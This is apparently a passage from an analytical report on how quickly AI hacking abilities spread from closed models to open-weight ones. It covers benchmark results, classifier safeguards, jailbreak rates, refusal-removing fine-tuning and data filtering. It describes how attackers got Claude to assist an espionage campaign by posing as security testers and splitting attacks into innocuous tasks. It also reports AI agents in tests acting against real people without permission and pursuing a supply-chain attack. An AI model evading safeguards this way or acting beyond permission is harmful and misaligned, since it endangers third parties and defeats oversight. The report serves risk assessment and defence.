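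The same caution applies to Z.AI's most prominently advertised result. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, the later version for vetted users. CyberGym uses known vulnerabilities. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that the test doesn't measure the ability to discover flaws, and that CyberGym's creators got nine confirmed new vulnerabilities from 759 program crashes after manual checking. A 0.7-point lead on such a test is very weak evidence of which model would find more flaws in practice.

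Z.AI also tested the model on real software, working with two universities and several Chinese security companies. It reports 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, including 1,097 of medium to high severity and some that were about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). The model is unlikely to have memorized flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades. But the count comes from the developer and its partners, and it does not separate what the model did alone from what the specialists contributed.

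### Where GLM-5.3 still trails

By the time GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview, the best closed models were already better. Even Z.AI's own results put GLM-5.3 behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench. In July, UK AISI and CAISI had reported that the most capable closed models ran code of their choice in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, compared with seven for GLM-5.3 in Japan AISI's tests. These figures probably overstate the gap, because the testers used different set-ups. Anthropic's count for Mythos Preview works out at between five and six tasks in 41, so either closed models had improved enormously in three months or some testers got much better performance out of the models than others did.

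Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on long network attacks, which require more than a good exploit. In 13 scenarios based on real incidents, the model had to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover when something failed. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The scenarios were not identical, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but GLM-5.3's scenarios would have to be much harder to explain the whole gap.

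Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. That delay is longer than the 143 days for building exploits. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was around four months behind leading American systems in hacking, while Barry's index puts the lag at six to seven months. These estimates do not necessarily conflict, because an ability that a developer trains for can catch up sooner than the rest. Axios reported that Z.AI trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. The model's hacking skills were therefore at least partly deliberate, although Z.AI called them "emergent" in the title of its launch announcement, which suggests a by-product of better coding.

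In software engineering, GLM-5.3 is close to the best closed models but does not match them. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense* reports that it placed second to Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a set of difficult programming projects, and that GLM-5.2 placed fifth. KrASIA concludes that Z.AI is becoming competitive in programming and some security work but does not have a stronger model than Fable 5 overall.

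These gaps limit what an attacker can hand over to the model. Someone who already knows how to move through a company's network may need the model only for the exploit, and for that person the ability arrived on 28 August. A less skilled attacker who needs the model to run the whole operation would find it much less reliable.

### Safeguards and the case for open access

Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards against helping attackers in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells Claude, so it benefits if customers and governments see open-weight rivals as reckless. It has less to gain from admitting that a free model nearly equals one it had considered too dangerous to sell, although that admission does support its case for restrictions.

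Other tests also found GLM-5.3's safeguards to be weak. Irregular used Z.AI's unmodified weights and met no refusals in any of its attack scenarios. Epoch AI triggered no safeguards in an experiment on the Firefox browser at any company that hosted the model, including Z.AI. The result for Claude covers only simple techniques, and UK AISI's universal jailbreaks show that skilled teams can do better.

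Z.AI says it gave GLM-5.3 several layers of protection. Baptista and Chen list systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. The company designed these to distinguish harmful activity from legitimate work such as fixing bugs or authorised security testing. Only the training comes with the downloaded weights.

Z.AI used the two weeks before it released the weights to test the model with selected security partners and strengthen its controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary arrangement with the lasting one at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models best able to exploit flaws. Z.AI then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and alter them. The delay was long enough for partners to find serious flaws and for other defenders to learn what was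 coming, but short compared with the 129 days that had already passed since Anthropic's announcement.

Z.AI argues for open access by criticising programmes like Glasswing. It says open-source maintainers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, without depending on a few closed-model companies to admit them. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had already faced this problem in 2026. When its staff investigated a break-in, commercial services blocked their requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead used GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials in-house.

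The example shows that safeguards can hinder defenders, although a vetted-access programme that included Hugging Face could have avoided this without giving the model to anyone else. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued the other side three days after the GLM-5.3 announcement, in a published warning about open-weight models with near-leading hacking skills. Both sides are partly predicting whether attackers or defenders will use GLM-5.3 more effectively. By 6 October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it, according to the researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Blanco cites, but attacks from private copies are hard to trace to a model.

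### What defenders did with the interval

Defenders in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, or about 70 a day even when averaged over the full 143 days. Somebody then has to confirm each flaw, write a fix that breaks nothing else and get it onto users' machines. Until then, an attacker with a similar model can exploit the flaw. The count therefore measures the work the head start created as well as the protection it gave.

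Completed repairs are easier to see in Firefox. Its developer, Mozilla, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. That figure covers only one organisation, so dividing it by 10,000 would not give Glasswing's overall repair rate. Mozilla has its own security staff and updates most users automatically. A small open-source project that received a similar number of reports would probably take much longer.

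Some of the flaws were in the sandbox, a barrier that stops a compromised web page from reaching the rest of the computer. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that an attacker can use such a flaw only after breaking into the part of the browser that the sandbox confines by another route. Fuzzing, the usual automated method of bombarding a program with unexpected input, rarely finds these flaws, and Mozilla says AI analysis covers the area much more fully. The count of 271 therefore includes many flaws that could not have caused harm on their own but could have completed a more serious attack.

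Bobby Holley of Mozilla argues that this work favours defenders in the long run. An attacker can spend months looking for a single flaw that automated tools miss, while a defender has to worry about all of them. If AI makes every flaw easy to find, the attacker loses that advantage, because the defender can find and fix the flaws first. The argument depends on defenders having early access to the tools, which Glasswing provided, and on fixes reaching users before attackers learn about the flaws from them.

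### Exploits in two days, updates every week

The second condition is harder to meet. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so a security fix appears in the source code before it reaches users in a new version. During this interval, called the patch gap, anyone able to interpret the change can use it to identify the flaw. Finding and fixing more flaws also gives attackers more fixes to study. In April, Chmura predicted that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would rise over the following months.

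Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this gap. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that the model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each version came out. In every case, visiting a web page was enough to let an attacker read files from the visitor's computer, which could include saved passwords. The model had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest success took 12 hours.

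Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights before any of the six versions came out, so the model could not have learned from later accounts of those flaws during training. It had to recognise which changes mattered and build on them, revising its approach when the browser's protections stopped it. This is stronger evidence of skill than a score on the older V8 flaws. The experiment also used a complete browser, whereas Japan AISI tested exploits against the V8 engine alone, without a browser's other protections.

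Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Epoch had first spent more than $100,000 on preparing a realistic test environment and on earlier trials. A criminal starting from nothing would also have some of those expenses, but not for every new version. Keeping up with weekly releases would cost about $52,000 a year if the method kept working. Japan AISI estimated that running GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench cost an average of about $17 a task. The sixtyfold difference gives some idea of how much harder a full attack on a current browser is than a test on an isolated component, though the full attack is still cheap by the standards of organised crime.

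Mythos Preview had done something comparable months earlier. In the study of newly fixed flaws, Anthropic reported that the model built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. Anthropic counted individual patches, while Epoch counted browser versions and let GLM-5.3 choose the most promising fixes for each one, so GLM-5.3's six successes out of six do not show that it is the better model. Anthropic's public models could also build some exploits with their safeguards off, so Mythos Preview was more capable than they were but was not the only Anthropic model with this ability.

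Epoch published its full report on 29 October, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). That was 205 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview and 62 days after GLM-5.3's weights became public. GLM-5.3 already had the ability in August, so anyone who downloaded it then and prepared as thoroughly as Epoch could have tried the same thing on earlier versions. Defenders who dated the threat from Epoch's demonstration would have been two months late.

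The attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox combined a flaw from the patch gap with a separate, unpublished one. Epoch reported the second flaw to Mozilla, whose fix in Firefox 159 on 27 October should make similar attacks harder. Months of AI-assisted hardening had not removed this flaw, unless Mozilla introduced it during that time. Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed, although Epoch spent around $100,000 on computing there as well. Ament and colleagues do not treat the failure as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They named Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due days later, as a candidate.

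Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If an exploit takes two days to build, an attacker may have five days to use it before the next update, and longer against people who delay installing it. Epoch recommends that developers keep security fixes private until they can ship them, move them from test versions to users more quickly, and avoid publishing several fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws. Secrecy may help less as models get better at working backwards from finished programs. Mythos Preview built eight complete exploits from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code Microsoft does not publish. Epoch has not tested whether open-weight models can do the same.

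## Closed models under safeguards: Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, 80 days before Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3. Fable 5 could build exploits without human help, but it came with safeguards meant to keep that ability from its users. The date the ability reached the public therefore depends on how much of it someone trying to misuse the model could get. If public release alone is enough, that date is 9 June.

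### One model sold as two products

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model at the same price, less than half that of Mythos Preview. They differ in what the service does with a request. A request to Fable 5 goes through these steps:

1. Classifiers check the request for signs of hacking, of dangerous biology or chemistry, or of distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model.
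2. If the classifiers flag nothing, Fable 5 answers. They can still stop the answer if it turns out to contain something harmful.
3. If they flag the request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice.
4. Anthropic keeps the request and the answer for 30 days, so that it can look for attacks spread over many requests.

Step 3 works differently for companies that build their own software on the model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, their software receives a refusal that names the classifier responsible, and the companies have to arrange for another Claude model to take over. The hacking classifiers don't apply to approved defenders who use Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* now lists Fable 5 as a legacy model, but the company still offers Mythos 5 only to organisations it has verified.

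The distillation classifier, unlike the others, is meant to stop people from copying Claude's abilities into competing models, which somebody could then release without safeguards. Anthropic says it has caught large-scale attempts. If such copying works, a closed model's public release helps its open-weight rivals catch up, and blocking the copying should lengthen their lag.

Fable 5 made no progress on any of Anthropic's hacking tests when classifiers were blocking flagged requests. Nobody tried to evade the classifiers in those tests, so the result applies to someone who just asks for help with an attack. An outside partner added 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques to single harmful requests, and Fable 5 complied with none. Anthropic also let an automated attacker try for up to 400 turns, starting again whenever the safeguards blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than earlier public models,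 but most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic does not say that every attempt failed.

Programmers therefore got a better coding model on 9 June, and approved defenders got a cheaper replacement for Mythos Preview with similar or somewhat greater ability. Would-be attackers who asked for an exploit got either an answer from Opus 4.8 or a refusal, so they gained nothing new unless they could get past the classifiers.

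The June date also partly reflects progress on safeguards. Axios noted that Anthropic had recently considered this class of model so disruptive that no existing safeguards were sufficient. It changed its position in 63 days, after doubling the staff working on the problem in the month before launch. A lag counted from 9 June therefore leaves out the time Anthropic spent building classifiers for an ability it already had.

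### The order of 12 June

On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign nationals, including those it employs, access to its Mythos and Fable models. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies this as an "is-informed letter", which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The firm calls this use of export controls unprecedented.

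Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including the Americans whom the order did not cover.

| Date in June and July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to approved defenders |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department issues its order, and Anthropic suspends both models |
| 16 June | Z.AI publishes the weights of GLM-5.2 |
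| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department withdraws the licence requirement |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide |

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government did not publish the order. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Because the order is unpublished, most of what outsiders know about the reasons for it comes from Anthropic. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the letter cited national security without giving details, and that officials described a possible jailbreak only verbally.

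Anthropic later traced the concern to researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit code.

If Anthropic is right, the researchers had reached what it calls the safety margin. Its classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and a narrow jailbreak may unlock only some of those harmless tasks. On 12 June, officials could not rule out a universal jailbreak, and waiting could have left attackers with a very capable model. But this does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose approved users already worked without the hacking classifiers and so needed no jailbreak. The government may have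 had a broader concern about foreign access that it did not explain publicly.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then told the company in a letter that it no longer needed a licence (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the settlement as a fragile truce.

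The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a closed model quickly, but that doing so can also cut off users unconnected to the problem. Approved defenders lost Mythos 5 for at least 14 days because of a weakness in a product they were not using. Meanwhile, anyone could download GLM-5.2 from 16 June. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in CAISI's hacking tests, and Opus 4.6 had reproduced the exploit code, so GLM-5.2 very probably could too. If so, the suspension did not stop anyone from getting that ability.

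Anthropic has since proposed that the industry score jailbreaks on four points: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. The first point ties the safeguards on closed models to progress in open-weight ones, because a jailbreak that unlocks a rare ability today will score lower once people can download a model with the same ability.

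### Testing with safeguards on and off

SaferAI, a non-profit, compared how models respond to dangerous tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark. SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in ability. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI said, "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." A somewhat weaker model that always helps may be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that usually refuses.

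The test shows what each model would do, but an unfinished benchmark can't show what Opus 4.7 could do. The number of refusals also doesn't show how much work it would take to get around them.

Independent testers had similar trouble with Fable 5 in June. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the model refused some test questions and passed others to Opus 4.8, so even professionals could not readily tell which model they were measuring. If a tester counts Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's, Fable 5's score will be too low and an open-weight model will seem to match it too soon. Some testers also withheld their private questions from Fable 5 because Anthropic would store them for 30 days, which removed some of the best evidence for measuring the lag.

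UK AISI avoids these problems by asking developers to switch the safeguards off. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest test so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in, unlike The Last Ones, the simpler network the institute used earlier. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the network's design had passed a security review. Both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

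GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A set-up error had given the model a head start, and no security team was watching the network, so a well-run company would be harder to attack. The public version, with its safeguards on, might have refused the task at the start.

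A test with safeguards off shows that an ability exists by the date of the test. The warning window opens when the testers publish the result, even if no customer can yet use the ability. In April 2026, for example, UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. In July it reported that the open-weight Kimi K3 had completed it once in ten attempts. Defenders who acted on the April report had about three months to prepare for an attacker with a private copy. Those who looked only at what public models would do with safeguards on might have missed the warning. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre drew the same lesson from Zero Energy and told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

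A safeguards-on test shows when an ordinary customer can use the ability. Its result can go out of date much faster than a safeguards-off result, because the developer may change the classifiers or somebody may find a jailbreak. Fable 5's safeguards changed within three weeks of its launch. Governments need the safeguards-off test to know what to prepare for, and the safeguards-on test to know how urgent the danger from that model is today.

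Testing a model with its safeguards off can endanger people outside the test. In one exercise, UK AISI ran seven models 122 times in total on two simulated networks, with the developers' classifiers off and internet access on, conditions a capable attacker might have. Some of the AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. UK AISI later examined why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). Testers who turn safeguards off to measure what a model can do therefore have to contain it by other means.

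### The espionage campaign of September 2025

A real attack gives better evidence of what gets through safeguards than any test. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with Claude, against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

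Claude's training should have made it refuse to help. The attackers said they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. Their software also divided each attack into small technical jobs that looked harmless on their own, so Claude did not detect that they were parts of an attack.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The attackers chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from scanning a network to breaking into it. In one typical case, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a flaw and write an exploit for it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes supervising. At the busiest times, Claude carried out several operations per second, far more than a human team could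 manage.

The 80 to 90% figure measures the amount of work, not its difficulty. People built the system that coordinated the attacks, mostly from standard security-testing tools that anyone can download. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes claimed to have stolen passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery. Claude mainly let a small team attack many organisations at once, rather than giving it a new kind of attack.

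The operation was so large and sustained that it eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company banned the accounts involved as it found them. It also warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

This came too late for some victims. The attackers had already stolen data, and in one case Claude had created a hidden account they could use to return. Anthropic found signs that the group had passed lasting access to other teams. Banning the group's Claude accounts did not close those entry points, although a warned victim could look for them. Some attacks may also have failed because of Claude's mistakes or the target's own defences, rather than Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic does not give a start date, so nobody outside the company can tell how long the campaign ran before it was noticed.

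The attack also shows that a dangerous ability can reach serious attackers without anybody publishing the weights. Open-weight models were then at least six months behind closed models in hacking by UK AISI's measure, so the group probably got better help from Claude than any open-weight model could have given it. But it also risked being noticed by the developer, which it could have avoided by running its own copy of an open-weight model. Outsiders learned of the campaign in November, about two months after Anthropic detected it.

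The attackers had to get past Claude's refusal training and avoid notice for a while, but they did not face the barriers that Anthropic built for Fable 5, so their campaign does not show that Fable 5 could be misused as easily. Anthropic improved its hacking classifiers after the campaign, though even Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had none that blocked hacking requests. Misuse of Claude continued after the campaign. Anthropic published another report on misuse in September 2026, which the threat library Malpedia indexes under 37 group labels, but the number of labels alone does not show how many of those groups did serious damage.

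### How well safeguards hold against experts

UK AISI's published results give no reason to expect that any safeguard will hold indefinitely. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 leading models and found jailbreaks for every one, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). In February 2026 it announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anthropic acknowledges that UK AISI also made progress towards a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 during brief testing before the launch. By 30 June nobody had reported a complete one.

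Specialists produced these results, and automation may reduce how much of their time an attack needs. Anthropic does not expect to stop every jailbreak. It aims to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it can catch the people using them before they do large-scale damage.

OpenAI has published figures that help show how much such an obstacle hinders an attacker. In its own tests with jailbreak attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of forbidden hacking requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average to get one answer, which is between two and three for GPT-5.6 Sol and about twelve for GPT-6 Astra.

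Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from each refusal and may need fewer than twelve. He may also be asking for something the model never provides. But each failure gives the company another chance to notice him. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky and looks for patterns across their conversations, so an attacker may lose his account before he finds a method that works. A complete attack also needs many answers, and a single successful jailbreak may not supply them all.

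Safeguards reduce misuse, delay it and make it easier to detect, but how much depends on the attacker. Someone who gives up after a few refusals may get nothing useful from a closed model and have to wait for an open-weight one. A state-backed group with time, skilled staff and replacement accounts may get much of the capability soon after the closed model's public release, though it risks being caught. The warning time for such a group can therefore end while the model is still closed.

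## What open-weight models can do after retraining: gpt-oss and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Attackers have to work around a closed model's safeguards, but they can download an open-weight model and change the model itself. An open-weight model's test scores when its weights are released may therefore understate what it can do a few months later. How much they understate it depends on why the model fell short. A model that refused a task may already have the skill for it, which a little retraining will bring out, while a model that tried and failed has to learn something first.

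### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models had usually estimated the danger by reporting how often a model refused harmful requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) argues that this measures only the released version, which determined attackers can retrain. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues therefore retrained it to be as dangerous as they could make it, producing one version for biology and one for hacking.

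The researchers assumed the attacker would be a skilled team with relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, able to retrain gpt-oss extensively but not to build such a model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they trained the model to stop refusing requests. They then trained it further on biology, giving it a web browser, and on hacking puzzles, giving it the usual security tools.

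They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", a capability threshold in its risk framework. In biology, a model reaches High when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the most dangerous version of gpt-oss scored below o3, it would presumably be below High too. The open-weight models were a baseline for what attackers could already download.

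Retraining easily cut the model's refusal rate to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored higher than human experts.

Adding skill was harder. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one test and trailed it on the others. In outside tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it was about level with o3 on average and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528. It was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had built training data for that task.

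Retraining gpt-oss on 264 hacking puzzles barely improved its hacking. Its gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and it still scored below o3. Neither model got through any of five simulated networks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so refusals had not been hiding any ability. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too soon, which the hacking practice did not fix.

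An attacker could also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional puzzles. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on a private computer might be able to make that many attempts, but on a live network, hundreds of failures would probably alert the defenders.

These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology with open-weight models, but would not significantly advance the frontier. If they were right, no High-level ability arrived when the weights were released, and none would arrive later through the kinds of retraining they had tried.

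OpenAI did not retrain the rival open-weight models, so their worst-case ability was probably higher than the comparison suggests, which would mean gpt-oss added even less to the existing danger. But the worst case for gpt-oss may have been higher too, because the retraining data were limited and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and the tools were simple. The researchers also did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Attackers' methods will keep improving after such a test, while the weights remain available.

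Wallace and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in comparing each new model with existing ones. A developer can justify each release by showing that the new model is only slightly more capable than the last, but a series of such releases can still reach a dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues recommend judging a model's absolute ability as well.

Published repeats of the test by other developers in 2026 are hard to find. Tse and colleagues call worst-case tests with hostile fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release, because ordinary tests show only the minimum an attacker could get from a model. Their example of a careful release, Z.AI's own GLM-5.3, relied on tests by vetted partners, which is not the same as building a deliberately misusable version and publishing its scores. In October 2026 Moonshot published the reverse experiment, in which it removed dangerous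 training material and measured how much ability the model lost.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In its launch post on the Kimi website, Moonshot describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on general text. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot noticed that the model became better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general text it used midway through training and to security tasks later in training. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish, but kept general coding tasks.

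Moonshot then measured the effect on an in-house test built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to get past the program's protections and run any code it chooses. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the following scores.

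| Model | Tasks solved | Number solved, if the test had 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 |

All four percentages fit a test of 21 tasks, though also one of 42 or 63. If there were 21, the cuts lowered the model's score by two tasks, a difference that could easily be luck. The ten-task gap between Kimi K3 and the released K3.1 Pro is much less likely to be luck.

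Taken at face value, the cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. They also left it with about five-sixths of its improvement over K3. An attacker might make up most of the loss simply by trying again. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, the share of tasks solved in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the chance of success per attempt. The reported scores would then mean that p fell from about 54% to 43%, and one extra attempt would bring the released model back up to 89%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra attempts would help less than this. But someone with a private copy can make far more than four.

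Few developers publish results with and without a safeguard, so the experiment is useful even though outsiders cannot check it. However, it tests the model only as released and does not measure how quickly someone could restore the missing skill. Restoring it may be fairly easy, because the cuts applied to later stages of training. K3.1 Pro starts from Kimi K3, so it probably still has whatever K3 learned about hacking from its original training text.

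According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot says it does not want its open weights to extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability". On Moonshot's own test, the cuts to K3.1 Pro's hacking ability put it below DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an existing open-weight model, instead of above it. Moonshot also argues that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. By that argument, an ability has arrived once a closed model with that ability goes on sale, which is too early for attackers who cannot get past the closed model's safeguards.

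### Knowledge a model never learned

A developer can also filter the data before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports joint experiments by EleutherAI, UK AISI and Oxford that tested this. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, after removing text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. A more selective version used a classifier in the final stage to keep harmless documents that the list had caught. Filtering added less than 1% to the training compute, and the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

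The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on specialist text through the full test of 305 million tokens and 10,000 steps, or small adjustments of the weights. Attackers can usually undo defences added after the main training within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not restore the missing knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the strongest of the later defences, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects.

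This resistance is less impressive given how little the attacks cost. Each took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to retrain a model at all could cheaply continue for longer. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain than computing time. Another research group had spent more than $200,000 creating the specialist texts and accompanying tests, and had chosen fairly harmless material. A data set with dangerous content might require rarer expertise.

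O'Brien and colleagues tested the weakness to information supplied in the prompt with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. They point out that someone who can find the right document could read it without the model's help. This is less reassuring if the model can explain the document to a beginner or combine it with hundreds of others.

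Removing only some of the biology text from a model's training data may achieve little. For gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text it used from several biology data sets. It did not reduce the biology data in this way for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability. After OpenAI removed the refusals from both models, they did about equally well in biology.

Later studies disagree about how hard it is to reverse filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) studies filtering that removes individual words and passages instead of whole documents. It concludes that a developer could train the missing subject back in fairly efficiently, but that doing so would still be quite expensive for an attacker.

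*DETER* (2026) reports less encouraging results. Its largest models have about a billion weights. After fine-tuning on only 100,000 tokens, the filtered ones predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model did before fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues' models had withstood about 3,000 times as much fine-tuning. In *DETER*, a technique that works against learning the unwanted text during the initial training raised the number of tokens needed to 2.09 million, which is still very little.

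Differences between the experiments may explain much of this gap. A model can get better at predicting medical text by learning its vocabulary and style, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models knew particular facts. The *DETER* models were also much smaller. Even so, the results make it risky to treat 300 million tokens as a general measure of how much retraining a filtered model can withstand.

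None of these experiments tested hacking. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. Building an exploit depends heavily on general programming, which Moonshot deliberately kept in Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. That may be one reason the cuts had so little effect.

### When a retrained ability arrives

The day on which misusers can get an ability from an open-weight model is the weights date plus the time they need to bring the ability out:

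T_usable = T_weights + R

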